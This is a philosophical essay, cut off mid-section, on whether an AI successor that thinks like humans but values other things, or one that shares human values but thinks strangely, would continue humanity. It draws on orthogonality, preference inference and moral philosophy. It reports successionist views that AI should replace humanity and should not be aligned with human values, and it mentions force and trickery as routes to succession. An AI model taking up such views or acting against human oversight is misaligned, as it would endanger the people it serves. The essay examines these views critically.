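# Humanlike minds with other values, and human values in unfamiliar minds: which would continue humanity?

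## Two imagined successors and the question they raise

Humanity may one day have successors, beings that run the world after humans have stopped running it. Most recent writing on the subject concerns artificial minds, and the view that AI replacing humanity could be acceptable or even desirable is called successionism. Much of the dispute depends on whether the successors would be "like us", which can mean either that they think as humans do or that they care about the same things. AI successors are often compared to children, but the comparison cannot show which likeness matters, because children usually have both.

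Two thought experiments separate having a humanlike mind from having human values. Successor A reasons exactly as humans do but pursues different ends, while Successor B holds human values but thinks in ways that humans would find strange. One can ask whether each is possible, which, if either, would continue humanity, and whether likeness of mind adds anything once values are shared.

### The two cases

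Suppose the last humans die of old age centuries from now, after many generations of people choosing to have fewer children. They leave their towns to minds they built. A river is rising above one of these towns, which has a library, a cemetery and many stray dogs.

In one version, Successor A is in charge of a river. One of its engineers remembers the flood of eleven years ago, mostly its smell. She sketches a dam, grows fond of the sketch, defends it against a colleague for an afternoon, and sees the mistake the next morning while thinking about something else. A human engineer could follow every step. But Successor A values regular curves in rivers for their own sake, and a town stands where a curve would go. The engineers open the gates upstream and flood the town, with its library, graves and dogs, and feel neither cruelty nor regret.

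In the other version, Successor B manages the river. It has no inner speech and does not remember past floods as events. It represents the valley by several thousand quantities for which no human language has words, and it makes every decision about the valley at once. A human with the complete record could spend a lifetime checking the numbers without ever following the thought. Successor B moves the books and the dogs uphill. It also builds a wall around the cemetery, because it promised the last residents that it would look after their graves. It regrets using stone that it wanted for housing its own young. It cares about both promises and the living, and it finds, as people do, that the two can conflict.

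Four conditions are the same in both versions, and each removes a reason unrelated to thinking or values for preferring one successor. Both successors are conscious, which on most views makes them moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake. Otherwise, a reader might reject Successor B on the suspicion that it has no experiences. Both are equally capable, so neither is more likely to last. Humans made both, so they are equal in descent, the causal line that runs from humans to a successor by birth, copying, teaching or training. Both also inherit from humanity without violence.

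The assumption of non-violence is the hardest to grant. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, holds that the main routes to an actual succession are force and trickery. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, doubts that humans would survive for long beside more powerful successors, who would find them useless and a drain on resources. If either is right, a peaceful succession is improbable, and a favourable verdict on Successor A or Successor B would not justify building one. Non-violence is assumed here to isolate two variables, and a forecast would have to drop that assumption.

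### The grid

With those conditions fixed, only cognition and values vary, which gives four possible successors.

| | Shared values | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar cognition** | An ordinary human descendant | Successor A |
| **Unfamiliar cognition** | Successor B | A complete stranger |

Choosing between Successor A and Successor B changes both variables at once. Someone who prefers Successor B gives shared values more weight than familiar thinking, at least in these amounts, but may still believe that familiar thinking matters. Comparing Successor B with the ordinary descendant tests this, because they have the same values and differ only in how they think. If neither is preferable, then cognitive kinship (similarity in how two minds think, regardless of what they want) adds nothing once values are shared.

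Comparing Successor A with the complete stranger tests whether familiar thinking matters when a successor's values differ from ours. The answer may differ from the one for successors that share our values. A person could reasonably think that familiar thinking is good in a friend but worthless in a mind with other aims. It might even be a drawback there, since a rival who thinks as humans do can guess what humans will do next.

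The corners are the extremes of two scales, and real cases would fall somewhere between them. The ordinary descendant is also an idealisation, because people born in three hundred years will share some present-day values and reject others. The economist Robin Hanson bases an argument on how far the values of ordinary descendants may drift.

### What counts as cognition, and what counts as values

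Cognition means how a mind perceives, represents, remembers, infers and plans, as distinct from what it aims at. Two minds can be alike in cognition at one level of description and differ at another, so anyone who says they are alike has to say at which level. The usual scheme comes from *Vision* (1982) by David Marr, who studied human and machine vision. He described three levels for any machine that processes information. The top level is the computational theory, which is an account of what the machine computes and why. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, meaning the form in which the machine holds its information and the steps by which it gets from input to output. The bottom level is the hardware.

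Adding two numbers shows the difference. A schoolchild works in columns and carries the one, a shopkeeper slides beads on an abacus, and a chip adds in binary. All three solve the same problem using different steps and materials. In an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr described four levels rather than the book's three and called them "nearly independent". The problem determines the nature of the computation, while the choice of mechanism depends on the available hardware.

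The middle level, likeness of method, is the relevant one for the two successors. Likeness at the top level would roughly mean likeness in outward behaviour, with the same problems solved and the same outputs for the same inputs. That measure would not suit these cases, because it would make Successor B the humanlike mind. Successor B saves the books and keeps its promise much as a decent human council might, while Successor A behaves unlike a human as soon as its goals make a difference. Likeness of hardware is too strict, because Successor A could then exist only in flesh. So Successor A shares human methods, such as remembering in episodes, reasoning by analogy and attending to a few things at a time, and it may run on any material that supports them. Human brains also differ from one another, so "exactly as humans do" can only mean within the human range.

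A mind's values are the things it cares about for their own sake and would still endorse after reflection, the process by which it revises its values and extends them to new cases. Much of what people want is not a value in this sense. A woman who wants money to pay for her father's care values her father, not the money. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes does not value smoking. "Human values" means the overlapping and partly conflicting ends that different humans hold, including affection, fairness, knowledge, play and relief from pain.

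Holding such values faithfully takes more than complying with them. A machine might predict very accurately what people would approve of and do it only because its makers reward it, perhaps without holding any human values itself. Successor B, by contrast, guards the cemetery because it cares about the promise. The grid assumes that how a mind thinks and what it values can vary separately, which needs an argument. Reflection is hard to place in either category, since it is thinking about what to value.

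### Three senses of continuing humanity

A successor might continue humanity in the sense that humanity would still exist. It might instead preserve what people had reason to care about in humanity's survival, whether or not it counted as humanity. Or it might create a good future, one with a great deal worth having.

The distinction between the first sense and the second comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is not what matters in survival. In his best-known case, surgeons split a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Two people wake up, and each seems to remember the man's life and has his character and plans. They are two different people, so they cannot both be the original man, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that the original man is neither of them and so, strictly, no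 longer exists. Yet the man would plainly have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it is hard to see how the success of the second could make the outcome as bad as death. Both people preserve what the man had reason to care about. Parfit took this to be psychological continuity and connectedness, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief, desire and character that link a person at one time to a person at another.

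Humanity could divide in the same way. If half of it became one kind of successor and half became another, there might be no good answer to which one was humanity, yet people today might still find in both everything they had hoped would last. The third sense, whether the future is good, is also independent of the other two. A flourishing civilisation that arose in another galaxy and never heard of Earth would make a good future without continuing anything of humanity. Human descendants who lived in misery for a million years would count as humanity going on, but their future would be bad.

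Extending Parfit's argument from persons to humanity relies on an analogy that is weaker in some places than in others. Humanity has no single stream of memory, and whether a later population is "the same humanity" may be partly a matter of convention. The argument also leaves the choice between the two successors open, because psychological continuity, as Parfit describes it, includes memory, belief, desire and character, and so covers parts of both cognition and values. Someone can accept that identity is not what matters and still not know which successor keeps more of what does matter.

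### Where the question comes from

The best-known early account of artificial heirs is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book opens by forecasting that robots with human-level intelligence will be common within fifty years. It describes a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped it, and presents this as a good outcome.

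Moravec explained his reasoning more clearly in a later essay, *The Universal Robot* (1991). He argued that humans have two kinds of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other by culture, which passes from mind to mind through example, language and books. He thought that culture already held far more of the information and could carry on without biology once robots became fully intelligent. He wrote that after about 2050 machines could replace people in every essential task and spread through space, while humans kept the Earth as a kind of nature preserve. He called the machines children of the human mind because, in his view, they were learning human skills, sharing human goals and being shaped by human values.

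That description conflates the two likenesses that Successor A and Successor B separate, and Moravec's own texts are hard to reconcile with it. The same essay predicts that robots will slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own", but doesn't explain why those purposes should stay close to human ones. In *Mind Children*, Moravec describes a robot that could do a person's thinking and acting even if the details of its body and mind were quite "inhuman". In Marr's terms, such a robot would be like a person only at the top level.

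Moravec also imagined a human moving from familiar towards unfamiliar cognition, one reasonable step at a time. In the 1991 essay, a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain layer by layer into a computer, removing each layer once the simulation matches it, and the patient never loses the train of thought. The patient then speeds up ten-thousandfold, delays the onset of boredom and adds memory, until old friends complain that the result is more machine than human. Moravec leaves open how much of what the patient cared about survives these changes.

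Technology executives took up the argument in the following decades. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for resisting a takeover by digital minds, according to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Two years later Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. Altman wanted to avoid the first outcome. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Musk used the same phrase approvingly, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader.

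By then successionism had become a public controversy. Samuel's article describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "worthy successor", held in New York in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Its organiser, Dan Faggella, wants consciousness and value to spread, whoever carries them. Samuel defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to align AIs with human values, since the AIs may turn out to be morally better. People who hold that view have deliberately dropped the requirement that a successor share human values.

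Other successionists base their case on AIs' descent from humans. A researcher at a large AI company told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because developers had trained the AIs on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, compared AIs to children and said that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. Successor A and Successor B descend from humans in the same way, so neither argument gives a reason to prefer one to the other.

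Kulveit, writing from outside the movement, asks why such ideas spread. People who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think well of themselves. A story in which replacement is noble relieves that tension, and the image of AIs as children is a ready-made part of the story. A commenter objected that the essay psychologises opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same about AI safety. The objection has force, since the causes of a belief do not settle whether it is true, and Kulveit says openly that the main text sets truth aside. The appendix does contain arguments. One useful argument is that successionists slide from the modest claim that some succession might someday be desirable to the much stronger claim that the successions now likely would be good. The two imagined successors bear only on the modest claim.

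Torres objects to the term "AI successionism" because it covers people who want new, autonomous beings to displace humanity but leaves out those who want humans to turn themselves into something else, for example by uploading their minds. Torres expects biological humans to disappear either way. The distinction between new beings and transformed humans concerns lineage. It does not match the four corners of the grid, because an uploaded person could end up in any of them, depending on what the upload changed.

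Some people who would hand over control to AI want to keep humans alive. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. According to Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that humans should simply ask a godlike and benevolent superintelligence to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Both views require the AI to be benevolent but not to think like a person, so Successor B would qualify if it were powerful enough.

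## Can how a mind thinks be separated from what it values?

Successor A and Successor B are possible only if how a mind thinks and what it values can vary independently. Nobody has proved that they can. The closest claim is the orthogonality thesis, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes for artificial agents.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that in principle an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, an agent could excel at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on one island. He admits a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that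 urgently wants to become stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are logically possible. He adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, and he thinks a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. The thesis also does not imply that a machine's goals must be unpredictable, since we may know what its designers wanted or which human brain they copied. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis in similarly modest terms, saying that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

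Intelligence in this sense is also different from rationality in any richer sense. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. Parfit thought him irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly. The thesis can therefore hold whether or not reason itself dictates some ends. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) presents that question as one that divides followers of Hume from followers of Kant.

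The thesis is about how well a mind reasons, but Successor A and Successor B are equally capable and differ in how they think. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still believe that thinking like a human brings some human values with it, or that no mind can hold human values without thinking like a human.

### Values as filters on attention

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no intelligence able to cope with the real world could separate its thinking from its values, because of the frame problem. This is the difficulty of picking out what matters without first examining everything. A chess game with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns could go 30⁶⁰ (roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸) ways, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could list and score them all against a goal. Animals avoid the problem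 because their perception already includes evaluation. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it can reason about poison, and a cracking twig draws its attention because the sound may mean an enemy.

On this account, values help determine what a mind notices. Heylighen thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work in a similar way. They learn from human text which continuations are plausible, and they absorb the writers' knowledge and values together.

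The argument counts against a mind made of a neutral reasoning engine with one goal attached, but it is a weaker objection to the two successors. A mind needs some values to decide what to pay attention to, but the argument doesn't require those values to be human. Successor A can have as many values as people do, including a value for regular rivers, and it would notice a bend in a river the way we would notice a child near the bank. The claim about language models also concerns systems trained on human writing, which are a small part of the range of possible agents.

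Even so, the descriptions of both successors need small corrections. If values steer attention, Successor A will notice and remember different things than humans do and draw different analogies, so it can share human methods but cannot think exactly as humans do. Successor B can act on values about dogs and promises only if some of its several thousand quantities, however strange, change when a dog is in danger or a promise is about to lapse. This assumes that it can grasp such human concepts from outside.

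### Tea, coffee and the planner-reward problem

Even if thinking and values are separate in fact, an observer may be unable to tell which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person by two functions. The reward, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, habits and errors. If π stands for the person's behaviour, meaning what they would do in each situation, then

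p(R) = π.

The observer sees only the mind's behavior (π) and has to infer both how it plans (p) and what it values (R), which is like being told the sum of two numbers and having to work out both.

Take an agent that only ever chooses between tea and coffee, and always picks tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It likes tea | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
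| It likes coffee | 0 | 1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| It has no preference | 0 | 0 | Picks tea by habit, whatever the rewards |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Longer observation would not help, since this holds even when the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. So whatever someone does to help the agent, the outcome is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward that the observations cannot rule out.

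Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any pair that yields the behaviour is enough to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. All three explanations of the tea-drinker are close to that minimum. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into "do this whatever the reward" or "reward whatever this program does". The explanation with a perverse planner differs from the ordinary one by two minus signs, so length gives almost no reason to choose between them.

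With real people, simplicity may favour the wrong explanation. A sensible account of a person has to state which of their choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would treat this influence as an error, give its size for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduced the purchases would be shorter because it could omit all of this. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by examples. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right explanation has the code "0".

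Looking inside an agent may not settle what it values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, then presses another. Even someone who has read its whole program can describe the intervention as surgery that overrides what the machine wants, as release from a constraint, or as a change in what it enjoys. It would be similarly unclear whether an upgrade to a successor's mind had changed its values.

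Sometimes the details of how a mind thinks do reveal what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his is even stronger. She calls his bet. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If the program estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants him to win, perhaps to flatter him. An observer could tell the two motives apart by reading the code, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance. Successor B's quantities have no names in any human language, so an observer would struggle to check any labels given to them.

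### Which assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose the better option but make random errors, and that the odds of a choice rise exponentially with its reward. Suppose the tea-drinker now takes tea nine times in ten. On this assumption, the reward for tea exceeds the reward for coffee by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, so an observer can infer the strength of the agent's preference from how often it lapses. The same record would fit an agent that usually seeks the worse option, with a difference of minus 2.2, so the data give the size of the difference but not its sign, which comes from the assumption.

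How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its preferences depends heavily on what one assumes about its mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If one assumes only that its average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, its behaviour reveals which action it prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how it ranks the others. Assuming the exponential pattern of errors allows much more precise estimates of its preferences, though people do not fit that pattern exactly.

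Another approach is to change the agent's circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it always fits the behaviour perfectly. This estimate generally differs from the true reward, and experiments in new environments may expose the difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists extra environments among the restrictions that narrow the possible rewards. But this works only when the observer already knows something about how rational the agent is. An agent that likes coffee but seeks the drink it likes least will avoid coffee in every café, just as a rational agent that dislikes coffee would. This matters for AI training because, as *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes, developers commonly treat users' choices as evidence of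 their true preferences.

Some readers of Armstrong's post thought he had exaggerated the difficulty. One commenter had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, not to stab anyone, and thought this was enough to reject the idea of a person who always wants the opposite of what they do. Armstrong replied that any single explanation is easy to reject, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. They agreed that a few obvious assumptions rule out the absurd explanations, but disagreed about whether a few more would leave a safe one. Armstrong's caution seems right for an AI that has to act on its conclusions, because a small error about human values could do great harm. But the two thought experiments require only that some differences between minds are clearly differences in values.

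People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. But some assumptions differ between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people report about their own values.

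### A preference that reverses with time

Some traits are hard to classify even with sensible assumptions. Consider a woman who discounts future rewards by the formula

value today = amount / (1 + 0.2 × days of delay).

Offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, she takes the 100, because the 110 is worth only 110/1.2 = 91.7 to her today. Offered 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days, she prefers the 110, which is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3 to her today, compared with 100/7 = 14.3 for the 100. Her preference reverses even though the extra wait is one day in both cases. This kind of discounting is called hyperbolic. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, never produces such a reversal.

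Many economists regard exponential discounting as the rational standard. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* sets out the case for that view before rejecting it. The main argument for the view is that a trader could exploit the woman. Suppose she is due 100 on day 30. She would pay a small fee now to receive 110 on day 31 instead. If she still uses the same formula on day 30, she will pay a second fee, of up to 8.3, to have the 100 at once. She then has the 100 she was already due, minus two fees.

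Callender replies that only a trader who knew when she would change her mind could do this, and that she may never meet one. Her answers on a single day also don't show that she will change her mind later, so researchers have to ask her again to find out. In a study he cites from rural Nigeria, researchers asked people twice, and 43.4 per cent changed their preferences. Only about half of those had shown a reversal like the woman's when they considered both delays on the same day.

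The reversal may also come from a belief about risk. If a reward faces a known, constant risk of disappearing, a person who cares only about the average outcome should discount it exponentially. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) observed that people's choices are consistent with a risk that falls as the delay grows. Someone unsure of the risk could reasonably believe this, since a reward that has lasted thirty days probably faced a low risk all along. If the woman's guesses about the daily rate of loss follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2, the chance that a reward survives t days is exactly 1/(1 + 0.2t), which is the discount in her formula. *A Vague Theory of Choice over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) instead attributes reversals to a "cognitive shortcoming" that makes events look more blurred the further off they are.

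Whether a successor without this reversal has lost a bias or a value depends on what caused the reversal. If the cause was uncertainty about risk or an unclear view of the future, a successor who is better informed or sees the future more clearly has lost nothing the woman cared about. But she may just care more about today. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, note that both neoclassical and behavioural economists allow people to care less about the future, and treat only inconsistent discount rates as a sign of irrationality. That suggests keeping her impatience and removing only the reversal.

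Removing the reversal also changes how much the successor cares about today or about next year. Suppose it multiplies value by 0.9 for each day of delay. It still takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow, which is now worth 99, and the reversal is gone because it also prefers 100 in 30 days to 110 in 31, by 4.24 to 4.20. But the woman gave a reward a year away 1/74 of its full value, while the successor gives it about two parts in a hundred million billion, so it has practically stopped caring about next year. A daily factor of 0.988 would preserve the weight she gave to a reward a year away, but tomorrow's 110 would then be worth 108.7, so the successor would wait for it and would lack her special concern for today.

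The reversal is probably best called a bias, because few people would defend it for its own sake. But correcting the bias also changes how much someone cares about today compared with next year, which is a better candidate for a value.

### Boredom, curiosity and loss aversion

Boredom, curiosity and loss aversion help a mind get what it wants, but people may also value them for their own sake. One way to test this is to ask whether people would still want a trait if it were no longer useful.

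Curiosity is useful because knowledge improves decisions. A successor could replace curiosity with a calculation and look for information only when the expected benefit justified the effort. It would never wonder what the residents of a vanished town had called their dogs, because the answer wouldn't affect any decision. Many people want to know useless things and are glad that they do. If humans value knowledge for its own sake, a successor that sought it only for its uses would lack a human value, however well informed it was.

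Boredom, similarly, stops people from repeating something once it stops being useful. Moravec's uploaded patient delayed boredom as if it were just an obstacle to work. Yet many people would feel that something was missing from a future in which a billion contented minds listened to the same song forever, which suggests that they value variety. Behaviour alone cannot confirm this. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed looking for bias in trades that return people to where they started, but with less than they had, and conceded that the test works only if trading has no value in itself. For example, a traveller who pays to visit three towns and return home has wasted her money only if she did not enjoy the journey.

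Armstrong and Mindermann list loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, among the human biases. With money, the label often seems right. Someone who counts losses double will refuse a coin toss that wins 150 or loses 100, because she weighs the loss as 200. Refusing a hundred such tosses, one after another, would probably leave her poorer than accepting them, because each would gain her 25 on average. The same tendency seems less like a bias in someone who will not exchange her childhood home for a slightly better house. If a flood destroyed the old library and Successor B built a larger one, people who had loved the old one would not think it had been replaced. A successor with no loss aversion of any kind might regard every library or friend as replaceable by an equally good one.

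The test depends on what people would want after reflection, and their answers may differ. *Reward learning summary* describes settling such questions as closer to defining values than discovering them. That seems right for these borderline traits, though not for every difference between minds.

### Unclear borders and clear cases

The distinction between how a mind thinks and what it values has clear cases even though its border is unclear, just as noon differs from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when day becomes night. Whether a mind adds in columns or in binary is part of how it thinks, while caring if dogs drown is one of its values. Curiosity and boredom lie somewhere in between.

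This reply deals with the borderline traits but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which applies to clear cases too. If a woman pulls a child from a river, her behaviour is consistent with her wanting the child to drown and being very bad at getting what she wants. People reject that explanation because they assume that others are usually better than chance at achieving their aims. Behaviour cannot prove this assumption, but almost nobody would give it up, and it lets us separate what a person values from how they think in the clear cases.

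People also may not have values that precede and cause their behaviour. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people learn their preferences socially, and these preferences change, as when someone who liked rock music comes to prefer electronic music. If so, a fixed reward function describes a person poorly. But values in the sense used here need not be innate or permanent. A woman who learned from her neighbours to care for graves, and who still endorses this after reflection, values doing so.

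Both thought experiments still work in a slightly weaker form. They specify what each successor values, so a reader does not have to infer it from behaviour, as anyone who met the successors would. Successor A uses human methods of thinking to pursue different ends. If it is bored and curious in the human way, it probably also shares a few human values, such as a liking for variety. Successor B must have some counterpart of human curiosity and attachment to hold human values faithfully. The two are therefore somewhat less different than the grid suggests, but they still differ over whether the town matters.

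Comparing Successor B with an ordinary human descendant needs more care, because the two are meant to have the same values. Someone who finds Successor B lacking may have imagined it without curiosity or attachment to old things, and so may have left out a value. For a fair comparison, Successor B must want variety, knowledge for its own sake and the survival of particular old things, as far as people would endorse those wants after reflection, whatever process produces them.

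## The successor that thinks as we do but wants other things

Successor A is possible only if a mind can reason as humans do without arriving at human values. Some Kantian philosophers deny that it can. They think anyone who reasons carefully enough about what to do must end up valuing other people, so Successor A's engineers have made a mistake or stopped reasoning too soon.

### Does reasoning commit a mind to valuing humanity?

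Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher at Harvard, gave the best-known modern version of this argument in *The Sources of Normativity*. She begins with people's ability to step back from an impulse. A hungry dog goes for the food, but a person who wants to stay in bed can ask whether wanting to is a good enough reason, and once they ask, they cannot act until they find an answer.

Her answer depends on how she thinks of herself. As a nurse, she has a reason to be on the ward at seven, but as the mother of a sick child, she has a reason to stay at home. Korsgaard calls such a self-description a practical identity. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them, nothing would count as a reason and she could not act. She needs some identity because she is reflective, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her humanity. If she treats anything as a reason, she must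 therefore think it matters that creatures like her have reasons, which means valuing her own humanity. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard argues more briefly that when people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, they express a value that they necessarily place on themselves.

The argument applies to Successor A more directly than to most imagined machines, because Successor A reflects as humans do. The Successor A engineer was fond of her sketch, but she stepped back from it overnight and saw the mistake. Korsgaard's reasoning implies that she must value her own humanity, meaning her reflective nature, even though she is not human.

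That does not yet require her to value anyone else's. To be consistent, she must admit that a townsman's reflective nature matters to him as hers does to her, but she could admit this and not care. Korsgaard accepts the objection but argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. Someone who knows a language cannot hear a sentence in it as mere noise, and if she hears her name called, she has to stop or decide to ignore the caller. If a man is tormenting a stranger and the stranger asks how he would like it, the man realises that in the stranger's place he would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop. Korsgaard thinks that he then has that obligation himself.

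Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, rejects the whole approach. She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly and would survive any amount of reflection. One is a Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun and makes no mistake of fact or logic. According to the philosopher Kenneth Walden, Korsgaard thinks practical reasoning commits everyone who engages in it to certain duties, while Street thinks it commits them to hardly anything.

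*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) distinguishes three responses to the coherent Caligula. Followers of Kant think no such person could exist. Followers of Hume, including Street, think he could exist and might have a reason to torture. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, agree that he could exist but say he would be wrong to act on his values. Only the Kantian response casts doubt on whether Successor A could exist, because Humeans and realists both accept that Caligula could.

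The step from public reasons to shared concern is doubtful. Caligula understands a scream as well as anyone does, which is why he enjoys it. He can even grant that his victim is a person with a life and a point of view, since he wouldn't enjoy tormenting a doll. Understanding a plea seems different from giving it weight, and Korsgaard's examples show only that people find it hard to do the first without the second. *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* reports that critics have repeatedly attacked this step, and defends a qualified version of her conclusion by appealing to moral sentiment instead. But if sentiment is needed to get from valuing oneself to valuing others, a mind with human reasoning and different sentiments can value itself without valuing others.

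Street's method has its own weakness. She makes Parfit's man who does not care about pain that falls on a Tuesday seem reasonable by imagining him calm in his pain, like a monk walking on hot coals. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell replies that the man's Tuesday pains may then hurt less, in which case he cares about suffering in the ordinary way. Chappell's test is to have the man choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will mistake for a Wednesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. Someone truly indifferent to Tuesday pain would choose the intense suffering, and Chappell still finds him just as irrational.

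Successor A's engineers know that the dogs will suffer when they flood the town, and they open the gates anyway. It would be a similar mistake to imagine that they do it because they think dogs are clockwork, since they would then differ from us in what they believe rather than in what they want. Many people would call their choice irrational too, but a mind with irrational ends can still exist.

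Even if Korsgaard were right, Successor A would keep many of its values. Her argument concerns obligations to other reflective beings and, by extension, to animals that feel pain. It might make the engineers move the dogs, but it would not make them care about music, or about the library for its own sake, or stop them preferring regular rivers. A civilisation could treat everyone justly and share almost none of our other goals.

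### Pebble-sorters and Babyeaters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, has imagined whole societies with values unlike ours. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a species cares above all about making heaps of pebbles of the correct size. Its members cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the sizes they accept turn out to be prime numbers. They might accept a heap of 91 until somebody arranged it in seven rows of thirteen. They argue and fight wars over heaps, and some are confident a clever enough machine would build correct heaps of its own accord.

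Reflecting on their values helps the pebble-sorters make better heaps but doesn't make them kinder. They are a poor model of Successor A in one respect, because they have one overriding passion, while a mind that thinks the way humans do would probably get bored with sorting pebbles.

The Babyeaters in Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) are closer. They are aliens who build starships, are loyal to one another and eat most of their own children. Their ancestors had far more offspring than could survive. A parent who spared its own young cheated the group, so eating one's children became their model of selflessness. The children can think, and they suffer. When a human crew is horrified, the Babyeaters pity the humans and urge them to take up the practice.

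A human reader recognises the Babyeaters' duty, self-denial and pity, and can follow all of their reasoning, but this similarity does not save the children they eat. The story also shows that different values need not look like an absence of morality, since the Babyeaters think about right and wrong as earnestly as humans do. But fiction cannot show that a humanlike mind would ever come to have such goals.

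### A brain without its social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes one way such a successor might arise. He studies a hypothetical "brain-like" AI whose designers have worked out how the human cortex and related regions produce intelligence. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that builds a model of the world and favours the plans it predicts will bring reward. A separate component determines what counts as rewarding. In humans this component consists of innate drives, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, but the programmers of a brain-like AI could put anything in their place.

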